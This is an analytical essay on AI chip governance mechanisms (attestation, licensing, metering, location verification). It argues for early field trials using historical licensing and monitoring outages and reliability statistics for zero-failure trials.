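# Learning from early field deployment of AI chip governance features

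## Chip governance features and the case for trying them early

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Writing on chip governance often refers to Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU with 80 billion transistors. Each server in a data center holds several accelerators and an ordinary processor that assigns them work, and fast links join the servers into a cluster. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of how many chips a leading developer trains on.

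These chips attract regulators because data and algorithms are much harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. A large training run needs physical equipment and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. A state can keep chips from a buyer. The number of operations can be counted, and it roughly indicates what a model can do. Existing rules already rely on these properties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

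Both sets of rules depend on people telling the truth. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Exporters are no better able to check what buyers tell them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

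Chip governance features would move some of the checking into the hardware. Four of them matter most: attestation, licensing, metering and location verification.

### How the four features work

Attestation is a signed report from a chip to a remote party, stating the chip's identity and which firmware (the low-level code that controls its basic functions) it is running. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and the matching public key is available to anyone. At start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and does not run it if the check fails. When a remote party asks for a report, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the loaded firmware and signs it with the private key. The remote party checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. The H100 already does this, using keys that Nvidia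 fuses into the chip at manufacture, mainly so that cloud customers can trust a machine they share with strangers. For a regulator, attestation is mainly useful as a basis for trusting other features, such as a meter, whose readings mean little if the owner could have swapped the firmware that produced them.

Licensing is a chip feature that allows full operation only while the chip holds a valid signed license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one version. The chip generates a single-use number, the issuer signs a license containing that number, and the chip verifies the signature against a public key stored permanently in its circuits. Because each number is used only once, an owner cannot reuse an old license. Each license allows a fixed amount of use, which the chip counts down, and at zero the chip slows or stops. How far it slows depends on the design. Ansari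 reports that in a scheme from the research organization RAND, a GPU with an expired license would fall back to 1% of its performance.

The off-switch design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each requiring its own authorization, so that an attacker could not defeat the feature at a single point. Ansari puts each block at about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, or half of one percent of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors looks tight for a block that must also resist attackers who measure its power draw or disturb its voltage. Licensing could make a smuggled chip worthless. The CNAS working paper adds that it can also make owners keep installing security patches, since they must keep renewing their licenses.

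Metering is a chip feature that counts use, such as operations or running time in clock cycles, in a record the owner cannot alter. The chip keeps the total in protected memory and periodically signs and reports it. A regulator could compare the total with what a developer declared, and a license that allows a set amount of use could rely on the same counter. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But Nvidia made them for debugging, and Ansari notes that anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them.

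Adding up operation counts across a cluster can count the same work twice, as an example in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) shows. One chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back labeled "3,000". If the first chip adds that label to its own tally, it gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The paper proposes that each chip keep a log that lists every contributing chip separately and send the log along with the data. For a million chips, the log would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

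Location verification means checking where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to trusted servers. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places narrow the area. Internet congestion only makes a chip look farther away than it is, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator who cannot rule out a forbidden location could assume the chip is there. The method fails if an owner can copy the key to a second chip somewhere else. It is cheap, though. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

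### Which of them exist

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and placed each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade a technology from idea (1) to proven system (9). "Currently deployable" covers levels 7 to 9, where functional prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" covers levels 4 to 6, where engineering work remains but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers levels 2 and 3, where the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype, and "Speculative" covers level 1.

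| Feature | What a regulator would use it for | What exists | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Confirming that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Commercial versions, including on the H100 | Near-term if it builds on commercial systems; requires R&D to withstand a state that holds the chip |
| Licensing | Disabling smuggled or unauthorized chips | Designs for AI chips; a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses for certain chip functions | Requires R&D |
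| Metering | Checking a training run against a legal threshold | Debugging counters; designs for protected meters | Requires R&D |
| Location verification | Showing that a chip is not in a prohibited country | Timing methods from internet research; secure hardware on the H100 that could answer the challenges | Near-term in software; requires R&D for a tamper-resistant hardware version |

None of the four features reaches the top tier in a form that would withstand a determined owner, and the features a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari based these ratings on a literature review and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The scale mostly measures whether a feature can be built, and shows little about how it behaves once a business is running ten thousand copies.

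Long lead times are another reason to start early. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to get new hardware into all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to displace older ones at the frontier. That totals 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts serious work. Firmware changes would be quicker, but they would rely on the chip's existing security.

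### From prototype to reliance

A feature can be "tested" or "deployed" in several different senses. A laboratory prototype shows that the idea can work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their "flexHEG" design, a separate secure processor, sealed with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure, oversees everything that goes in and out. They were assembling the prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, and did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. An invited attack by a red team, a group the maker pays or rewards for breaking the product, tests resistance to attack directly, but usually on a few units and with attackers who report what they find.

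A trial is a limited deployment, in working data centers, of a feature nobody yet depends on. It exposes the feature to conditions missing from the laboratory, such as heat, hardware failures, technicians swapping parts and customers with deadlines. A trial can also use log-only operation, in which the feature records what it would have done but blocks nothing. A voluntary service, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, goes to customers who want it for their own reasons. A legal mandate requires makers or owners to adopt a feature, as the Chip Security Act aims to do in the United States.

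Reliance begins when a rule or agreement depends on the feature working, which a mandate alone does not ensure. CNAS observes that governments need not use the features as soon as the law requires them on chips, so a licensing function could go unused for years. Officials can also rely on a feature that no law requires, for example by approving an export because the chips carry location verification. If nobody would have decided differently without the feature, the deployment is still a trial.

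### The argument in four premises

The case for an early trial begins with a worry about timing. The first serious use of one of these features might come in a crisis or at the start of a treaty, exactly when a failure would cost most. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. A feature that has never run in the field carries faults nobody knows of, a fault being a defect in design, code or procedure, whether or not it has yet caused trouble.
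2. A trial reveals some of those faults.
3. The maker can repair what the trial reveals before reliance begins.
4. The exposure costs less than the learning gains, exposure being what a deployment gives attackers: samples, time, code, observed behavior and a reason to try.

If all four hold, a limited early deployment is worthwhile for what can be learned from it. The benefit shrinks at each step. If a trial reveals half of the faults and the maker repairs half of those in time, three quarters of the original faults remain when people start relying on the features. The benefit of repairing the other quarter has to outweigh whatever attackers gained from the trial.

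There is good reason to think unknown faults exist. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the secure components in today's chips were designed to protect the owner from outsiders, whereas in governance the owner may be the attacker, and a much better motivated one. Much of the research on tamper protection also concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. For illustration, if each chip raised one false alert in ten years, an operator with 100,000 chips would face about 27 a day.

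Ordinary use during a trial can reveal failure modes, which are ways the feature can stop working or block legitimate users without anyone attacking it. Circumvention paths, which are ways for an owner or attacker to make the feature report or permit something it should not, mostly stay hidden until someone looks for them.

Repairing chips after deployment is more plausible for flaws in code than for flaws in circuitry. Petrie and Aarne would let deployed devices accept new rules only if a set number of authorized parties sign the update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop operating if it misses a regular update, due perhaps every three months. This would get a patch onto every chip quickly, but the update process could itself fail. A flaw in the circuitry may have to wait for the next generation of chips, and whether that fix arrives before anyone relies on the feature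 depends on how early the trial began.

The premise about exposure is the one a skeptic will challenge. O'Gara and colleagues note that the longer chips are in service, the more time adversaries have to search for a way around their security. If a feature sorts permitted workloads from forbidden ones, Petrie and Aarne write, an owner who does not mind detection could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. They doubt that anyone could keep the sorting rules secret from a state, and some agreements would need open rules anyway.

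Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open source so that every party can audit it. If it is, a trial would not give attackers any code they didn't already have. It would still give them samples and practice, but they would get those anyway once people rely on the features. The objection to a trial should therefore be that attackers get them earlier.

### Who has made the argument

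CNAS comes closest to making the case for early trials. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* says that the features will need substantial testing before anyone relies on them in adversarial settings. It recommends a staged rollout into successively harder environments, with red-teaming, bug bounties and a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips. The proposed design includes a security module that would force users to install patches. The report also proposes an early field deployment of firmware with a first version of licensing, on chips that exporters already plan to send to places with a high risk of diversion. Since the chips would go there regardless, this is nearly a trial. But it would put the first samples within reach of the people with the strongest motive to break them, which fits poorly with the advice to start in easier settings. A later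 CNAS working paper warns that rushed implementation without prior research and testing may force a trade-off between security and usability, but says governments could implement country-level location verification immediately.

O'Gara and colleagues make much of the argument about unknown faults and call for rigorous testing of existing components. They also want researchers to build tools now that governments can later choose whether to use. The flexHEG reports contain arguments for starting development early. Petrie and colleagues want the technology to exist by the time states need it, and Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors published RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers threats to such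 features, possible attack routes and protections against them, but does not mention a field trial.

None of the CNAS, O'Gara or flexHEG works sets out the four premises as a single argument or weighs the exposure from a trial against its lessons. Where they urge speed, they give other reasons. CNAS and Petrie and colleagues both expect development to take years and want it under way before the need becomes pressing. O'Gara and colleagues add that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these features, so delay enlarges the installed base (the chips already sold and in use), which is harder to govern afterwards. That is a reason to put a feature on as many chips as possible. Learning from a trial requires far fewer, perhaps a few thousand chips with cooperative operators, which would do almost nothing about the installed base. Putting a feature on every new chip, however,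 would give attackers far more samples than anyone needs to learn from it.

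## Faults that appear only in working data centers

The argument's first premise is that features never used in the field have unknown faults. Attackers will find some of them. Others can appear without an attack, such as when a certificate expires or a technician swaps a board and the feature locks out a customer who has done nothing wrong.

A fault needs to be treated separately from the trouble it causes, though people call both "bugs". Suppose a chip's attestation depends on a certificate that expires on March 1, and nobody is assigned to renew it. The fault is the gap in the maker's procedures, which exists from the day the service opens. The failure mode is that every chip fails its check at once on March 1. A wrong clock or a lost message could produce the same failure mode, and so could a power cut at the verifier, with no fault in the feature.

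Fixing a fault removes only one cause of a failure. A grace period or a spare verifier makes the failure less severe whatever its cause, but to build either, the maker must first know that this kind of failure can happen.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Engineers mostly test a feature on new, identical machines running the latest software. O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI developers use varied chip designs and network layouts, so a feature has to adapt to many kinds of cluster. Software versions vary too. If an attestation check depends on the chip's firmware, the server's driver and the verifier's list of approved versions, and three versions of each are in service, there are 27 combinations, and a laboratory that tests only the newest versions covers one of them.

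Updates create unusual combinations of versions. An operator with thousands of servers updates them in batches to keep the rest working, so old and new versions run side by side until the update is finished. Phala (2026), a cloud company that rents out servers with attestation, set aside six hours on April 1, 2026 to update the Intel firmware on one production machine. Phala explained in its notice that verifiers check the firmware level strictly, so a machine on an old level fails its checks and faces temporary restrictions. A machine can also start failing when nothing on it has changed, because its driver or firmware version is revoked. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked version is no longer usable, and the user must switch to another.

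Certificates, the signed documents used to verify a key, expire. On October 17, 2021, Google's SafetyNet Attestation service, which app developers used to check Android phones, was signing its answers with an expired certificate. Google told developers in *Outage* (2021) that they could still trust the answers, although the signature check would fail. It renewed the certificate about four hours after its first notice and thanked the developers who had reported the problem. That evening, Google found an app that was still failing because it had used up its request quota, probably by retrying so often.

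Attestation also needs a network connection. Intel's attestation service includes a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs, but it still fetches reference values and certificate status from Nvidia online. A data center that keeps its machines off the internet for security cannot complete the check that way. Access requirements can also change. Nvidia announced that its attestation services, which had not required a login, would require an access key from August 15, 2025. Operators who missed the notice risked having a working setup stop.

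Repairs create a problem that is partly one of record-keeping. Licensing and metering tie a permit or a running total of use to one chip's identity. When a technician replaces a failed board with a spare, the regulator's register shows that one chip has stopped reporting and an undeclared one has appeared. Smuggling would look roughly the same. The problem is less likely to appear in laboratories, where the people who swap boards know about the register.

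Operators have deadlines, so they look for workarounds when a feature gets in their way, usually without intending to cheat.

### A date left in the code

VMware sells software that lets one physical server run many virtual machines. On August 12, 2008, customers who had installed Update 2 of its ESX 3.5 product could not start virtual machines or move them between servers. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) traces the problem to a built-in expiry date that staff had mistakenly left active in the released version. Once a server's clock reached midnight, the software treated its license as expired, according to a letter from chief executive Paul Maritz quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008). VMware said the problem affected "many" customers and partners but gave no number.

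eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) reported that virtual machines that were already running kept running, and that switching off automatic time-setting and putting the clock back to August 10 would fix the problem. VMware listed much the same workaround but warned that it could break databases, mail servers and anything else that depends on the right time. Asked whether it could open a "licensing backdoor" within the hour, the company answered that its code had none. It withdrew the release from its download pages and promised an emergency patch by 6 p.m. that day. It also said it was closing a gap in its regression testing, the retesting of existing functions after a change.

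The case resembles a chip licensing feature whose permits expire on a set date, but the same fault could do more harm on a chip. VMware's check ran when a virtual machine started or moved, whereas the off-switch design could stop a chip in the middle of a training run. A server's owner can also get around a date fault by setting the clock back. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and counters that only go up among the components for chip governance, and a maker would have to protect both from the owner. Customers locked out by mistake would then have no workaround until the patch arrived. The chip design is safer in one respect, because a license that counts operations has no calendar date to get wrong.

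### Wrong answers and missing answers

Microsoft's Windows Genuine Advantage program checked over the internet whether a copy of Windows was properly licensed. From 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, August 24, 2007, until 11:15 the next morning, its servers rejected some copies that customers had paid for. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) puts the number at fewer than 12,000 systems worldwide. Their owners saw a message that their Windows was not genuine, and lost some visual effects, a speed-up feature and optional updates, but still received security updates.

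Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains the cause. Someone had accidentally sent pre-production code to the live servers. Those servers had not yet received a recent change that allowed stronger encryption of product keys, so they rejected valid requests. Staff reversed the mistake in under thirty minutes, which fixed activation, the step that registers a copy. They expected this to fix validation, the check on copies already in use, too. It didn't, and they had no monitoring to alert them. They learned of the problem by evening from forum posts and support calls. Support staff then told some customers that it might last until Tuesday, although engineers had already fixed it.

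Microsoft had planned for an outage by having Windows assume that a copy was genuine if the servers did not respond. This safeguard did not cover what happened, which was that the servers responded with wrong answers. The company improved its monitoring, sped up escalation and began work on extra checks to be completed before anyone could change the live servers. Security Garden's *WGA Improvements Announced* (2007) reports that by November Microsoft had also changed how it rolled out updates to those servers and was offering round-the-clock support in North America.

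Among chip features, this most resembles attestation, in which a remote party also judges whether a machine is what it should be. With attestation, though, a regulator who got 12,000 wrong answers about one company's chips might conclude that the company had swapped its firmware. Even in 2007, the wrong verdict led to a false accusation. In a comment under Microsoft's explanation, a software consultant in Germany described blaming a son and a daughter's friend for stealing the license key, and said both were still angry.

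The case also shows that an early trial cannot catch faults that arrive with later changes. The program was already running worldwide when a change to it brought the fault, so a trial held before anyone relied on the program would have ended before Microsoft wrote that code.

Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes an attestation outage on a single production server. The service that produces signed reports for Intel's protected virtual machines has to run on the same physical server as those machines. When it stopped on the night of August 29, 2025, every protected machine on the server lost its attestation, and new ones could not launch. No alarm went off, and Phala learned of the failure from a customer 71 minutes later. Engineers restarted the service and, 201 minutes after the outage began, confirmed that it had recovered. The lesson Phala drew was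 that it had no dedicated monitoring for the service. The outage was small and involved CPUs rather than GPUs, but an AI chip's attestation would depend on similar supporting services.

When a check got no response, Windows treated it as passed, while Phala's new machines could not start. A regulator would have to choose between these approaches. The first allows an owner to avoid the check by staying offline, while under the second, one stopped process on one server can block paying customers.

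### Conditions outside the specification

South Africa's prepayment electricity meters are a closer parallel to chip governance than the Windows or VMware checks, because the person who holds the device gains by defeating it. *On the reliability of electronic payment systems* (Anderson and Bezuidenhoudt, 1996) describes how engineers used cryptography to protect the meters from fraud. Anderson, who consulted on the project, wrote more about it in a later textbook chapter, *Monitoring and Metering*.

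Customers with prepaid electricity meters buy a 20-digit number in a shop. The number is an instruction to release a certain amount of electricity, encrypted with a key unique to the customer's meter, and it works only once. The meter counts the amount down and cuts the supply when the credit runs out. The same design, counting chip operations instead of kilowatt-hours, would combine licensing and metering in one device. South Africa installed more than two million of these meters during Nelson Mandela's presidency. By December 2019, there were 68 million meters in 98 countries built to the specification that came out of that work.

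One make of meter jumped to maximum credit when a brown-out cut the supply from 220 volts to 180. The maker had missed this fault because nobody had specified a brown-out test, and the environmental standards of developed countries were inadequate for African conditions. Residents of Soweto noticed and soon learned to profit from it. The maker had to remove 100,000 meters and replace the code in their permanent memory, which nearly bankrupted it.

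Another problem arose even though nothing had malfunctioned. The early system kept its keys in vending machines that each served one neighborhood, which worked as long as people bought their electricity near home. But many South Africans commute long distances and wanted to buy it near work. Engineers had to find a way to pass a meter's key between vending stations, and in 2007 they introduced a central online server. Testing the meters could not have revealed this problem, because it depended on where customers wanted to buy electricity.

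The meters also had an end date, because each token carries an identifier counted from a base date of 1993. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, explained that the count would run out in 2024, after which meters that nobody had recoded would stop accepting new credit. The designers knew this in the early 1990s and considered a longer count, but it would have made selling several tokens for one meter at the same time awkward, so they provided for a reset instead. Anderson expected the resets to cost utilities hundreds of millions.

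He advised designers that "you absolutely need prolonged field testing", because many errors and impracticalities first show up there. Similarly, Clay and McEntee (1996) reported that a British trial of remote meter reading had proved the concepts valid, but that installing and configuring the equipment had been considerably more demanding than the utility, Manweb, first expected.

A data center is much easier on hardware than a township power line in a thunderstorm. It has conditioned power, trained staff and a network over which a chip can report trouble, whereas South Africa's meters could not report back. But relying on tamper protection designed for smart cards to protect AI chips would repeat the mistake made with the meters, which was to borrow a standard from easier surroundings.

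### A trial that began before the treaty

VMware, Microsoft and the meter makers discovered faults in their products when customers already depended on them. GSETT-3, by contrast, was a trial of a seismic monitoring network. *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996) reports that a group of scientific experts decided in 1993 to test its design for the network. Talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions began at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. Full-scale operation began on January 1, 1995, while the treaty was still a draft and more than a year and a half before the experts submitted their report. The trial ran until February 20, 2000, when a permanent data center in Vienna took over, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

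Sixty countries took part, with 43 primary stations and 90 auxiliary ones sending data to one international center. The experts hoped that 99% of each primary station's data would arrive. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), they reported that only France and Japan had stayed above that level for a long period. Most losses happened at the stations, because of power cuts, lightning and broken equipment. Most of the national data centers that looked after the stations worked only office hours, so a breakdown could interrupt the data for a long time. In May 1995 the disks holding the international center's database failed, as did their duplicates, and the center was out of service for seven days.

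The experts asked for spare equipment at every level and a way to reach each national center outside working hours. They also estimated that any new operation takes about a year to settle down. The network improved. Before January 1996, analysts accepted only 20% of the signal arrival times that the software calculated automatically, and with new detection software they accepted 50%. North and Stead record another four-day database failure in March 1997, but this time the center still produced its bulletin for every day.

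In a shorter, six-week test a few years earlier, four data centers processed the same signals separately. Reconciling their results proved so complex that the experts decided to use a single center instead.

Location verification is the chip feature that most resembles the seismic network. Stations time the arrival of seismic waves to locate an explosion, much as servers time a chip's replies to locate the chip. In GSETT-3, the area in which the source might lie was larger than 1,000 square kilometers for most events, but small experiments using calibration data made the estimates considerably better. A trial of location verification could likewise be calibrated with chips whose locations everyone agrees on.

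The stations differed from data centers in their operators' motives. The countries running the stations had joined voluntarily and wanted the network to work, and a station that failed lost data without stopping anyone's business. The experts had also planned for stations to sign their data so that recipients could tell if anyone had altered it. Signing was the component most like attestation, but it got the least practice, because by 1996 the experts had tried it successfully on one sensor and had not extended it to the network.

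### Could a laboratory have found the same faults?

A maker could object that it can find these faults without customers, and without giving an attacker a sample. It can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. It can also simulate breakdowns, or build its own test cluster and deliberately cut the network, set the clocks forward and mix firmware versions.

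The objection is right that a laboratory test could have caught most of these faults, but some got through for reasons that better testing would not have addressed.

| Fault | Test that would have caught it | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| VMware's leftover timeout | Running the release with the clock set forward | Gap in regression testing |
| Microsoft's false rejections | Trying the new code on servers that lacked the encryption change | Staff sent the code live by accident |
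| Meters that gained credit in brown-outs | Lowering the supply voltage | Nobody specified the test |
| Phala's unwatched service | Stopping the service and waiting for an alarm | No monitoring of that service |
| Meters' keys held in one neighborhood | None on the meter itself | Designers assumed that people bought electricity near home |
| GSETT-3 centers on office hours | None | Staffing differed from country to country |

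Field trials are very valuable because they reveal more things worth testing. The tests in the middle column are easy to run and look obvious now, but someone had to think of them first. Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that a meter accepts only valid numbers would have been correct, but the meter would still have supplied free electricity at 180 volts because the specification did not mention voltage.

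Simulation has a better record of predicting physical performance than operational problems. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reported that GSETT-3 confirmed the theoretical estimates of what the network could detect in regions with good station coverage. But power supplies and spare equipment fell short of expectations, and recruiting countries took much longer than planned. This suggests that laboratory tests can establish how precisely a timed reply locates a chip, but will be much less useful for predicting how often the reply fails to arrive because someone changed a firewall rule.

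Laboratory tests are also better than field trials at finding faults that depend on the date. An engineer can set a clock to 2040 in an afternoon, but a field trial of Update 2 that ended on August 11, 2008 would have found nothing wrong with the license.

A vendor's test cluster is the strongest alternative to field deployment because it has real hardware at real scale, but the vendor's own people run it in the way the vendor expects. Even a company's copy of its own systems can mislead it. GitLab's *RCA*, a root cause analysis by a company that hosts software projects, describes expired certificates on some of its servers. Repairing them took about two days of troubleshooting, planning and maintenance, partly because tests in the staging environment, the company's rehearsal copy, gave different results from tests in its disaster recovery environment. The servers had started as a proof of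 concept, and staff later moved them into production without a readiness review. The same could happen to a chip feature if officials began to rely on a trial version because it was already there.

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they show that such faults occur but not how common they are. Nvidia already runs a licensing service for its software, and its status page showed 100% uptime for the 90 days to April 19, 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), which is evidence that not every such service is fragile. But the page covers only Nvidia's end, so it would not show a stopped process on a customer's server, like the one at Phala. The 90-day period is also too short to include most expiry dates.

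The premise that some faults appear only in working data centers therefore holds, but more strongly for procedures and surroundings than for code. A chip maker could remove many coding faults through careful laboratory testing before any trial, but it would still have to learn from operators how they update, repair and staff their data centers.

Log-only operation would reveal some of these problems but not all. On August 12, 2008, a log-only version of VMware's check would have recorded thousands of mistaken license refusals, and VMware could have fixed the timeout without inconveniencing anyone. It would not have shown that administrators respond to a refusal by turning back the clock, because they have no reason to work around a feature that blocks nothing. Learning that would require a trial in which some licenses actually lapse, on machines whose owners have agreed to it.

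## How much a trial without failures proves

A trial reveals a fault only if the fault causes trouble before the trial ends. The argument's second premise, that a trial reveals some of the unknown faults, therefore depends on how often each fault occurs and how much the chips are used. Suppose a maker runs a licensing feature on 10,000 chips for 90 days without a failure. Each chip runs for 2,160 hours, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. That is nearly 2,500 years of work for a single chip, but the maker can conclude less from this record than its size suggests.

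### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with a new operation that has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3 in n.

If each patient runs a risk r, the chance that n patients in a row are unharmed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit on r is the risk at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For n above 30, the limit is very close to 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues applied this rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major vascular injury. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

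For a chip feature, hours of use take the place of patients. With no failures in 21.6 million chip-hours, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.4 per 10 million chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would fail about once in 800 years, but a fleet of one million chips runs for 24 million chip-hours a day and would have about 3 failures a day.

The rule holds only if every chip-hour is an independent observation with the same risk, and if the feature stays as it was during the trial. Even then, small trials prove very little. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that it takes about 300 server-years without a catastrophic failure to show that such failures occur less than once per 100 server-years, so running ten servers for one year is not enough.

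The limit is also a worst case, and the true rate is probably lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate when there have been no failures. For the example trial, that gives about three failures a week in the fleet of one million. They prefer this estimate for comparing two options, because worst-case figures become too pessimistic when combined. A maker choosing between designs could reasonably use the lower figure, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on the feature has more reason to use the upper limit.

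### Faults that stay hidden

The rule of three covers only trials in which nothing failed. In most trials something will fail, and after fixing it the maker will want to know how often the remaining faults could cause failures. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows that if software starts with N faults and people use it for T hours while the maker fixes whatever fails, the expected failure rate afterward is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

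*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets out the reasoning. A fault that causes λ failures per chip-hour on average has a probability of e^(−λT) of staying hidden for T chip-hours. The maker removes the fault if it appears during the trial; otherwise it keeps causing failures at the same rate. Its expected failure rate after the trial is therefore λe^(−λT).

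A fault contributes most when its rate λ is 1/T, and that contribution is 1/(eT). A much more frequent fault contributes little because the trial almost certainly exposes it, and a much rarer one because it rarely occurs. For N faults, the limit is N/(eT). The table applies this formula to the trial of 21.6 million chip-hours and a later fleet of one million chips.

| Average time between strikes | Chance that the trial reveals the fault | Failures a day in the fleet if it stays hidden | Expected failures a day after the trial |
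|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million chip-hours | Over 99.9% | 24 | Almost 0 |
| 10 million chip-hours | 88% | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| 21.6 million chip-hours | 63% | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 100 million chip-hours | 19% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion chip-hours | 2% | 0.024 | 0.02 |

With 20 initial faults, the limit is 20 times 0.41, or about 8 failures a day. In that worst case, about 7 of the 20 faults would survive the trial, and each would cause slightly more than one failure a day.

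This limit is higher than the 3 a day from the rule of three because it holds whatever happens in the trial. Twenty faults of the worst kind would cause about 13 failures during the trial, one for each fault revealed, so a trial without failures is evidence that the feature has fewer or rarer faults. The N/(eT) limit is therefore most useful for planning a trial, and the rule of three for interpreting one without failures. To lower the limit for 20 faults to one failure a day, the maker would need about eight times as much use, such as the same 10,000 chips running for two years or about 82,000 running for 90 days.

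Bishop and Bloomfield make four assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change how often the others strike.
- Each fault's rate stays constant, which requires people to use the chips in the same way throughout.
- No two faults cause the same failure, so their rates add up.
- The maker notices and fixes a fault the first time it strikes.

The last of these is the least realistic. Phala, for example, learned from a customer that its attestation service had stopped. If a fault has to cause d failures before the maker removes it, Bishop and Bloomfield multiply the limit by d, so when d is 3 the limit rises from 8 failures a day to about 25.

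The maker also has to estimate N, which is difficult for a new feature. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from factors such as software structure or defect detection rates, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Bishop and Bloomfield partly get around this by showing that a maker who is unsure of N can use its expected value and still be on the cautious side.

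In another respect the limit is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible failure rate for that particular trial, while the rates in real software vary widely. Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that the logarithms of the rates roughly follow a bell curve.

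### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours before its first failure. A three-month trial with 21.6 million chip-hours and no failures therefore gives even odds of another 21.6 million without a failure, and one million chips would run for that many hours in less than a day. A maker with no other evidence should think it as likely as not that the first failure will come on the first day of full-scale use.

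Littlewood and Strigini wrote mainly about systems such as aircraft controls, which are usually required to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Without strong prior evidence, showing this by testing would take about a billion hours. Extra testing also improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In their data from one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only about 3.6 times as long.

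They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. The example trial would have about a 60% chance of missing such a fault, but a fleet of one million chips would hit it about 200 times a year.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message still held, though they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and judged the results correctly. Some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, believing that they tempt people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini answered that the uncertainty exists anyway, and that probabilities are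 the natural way to argue about it.

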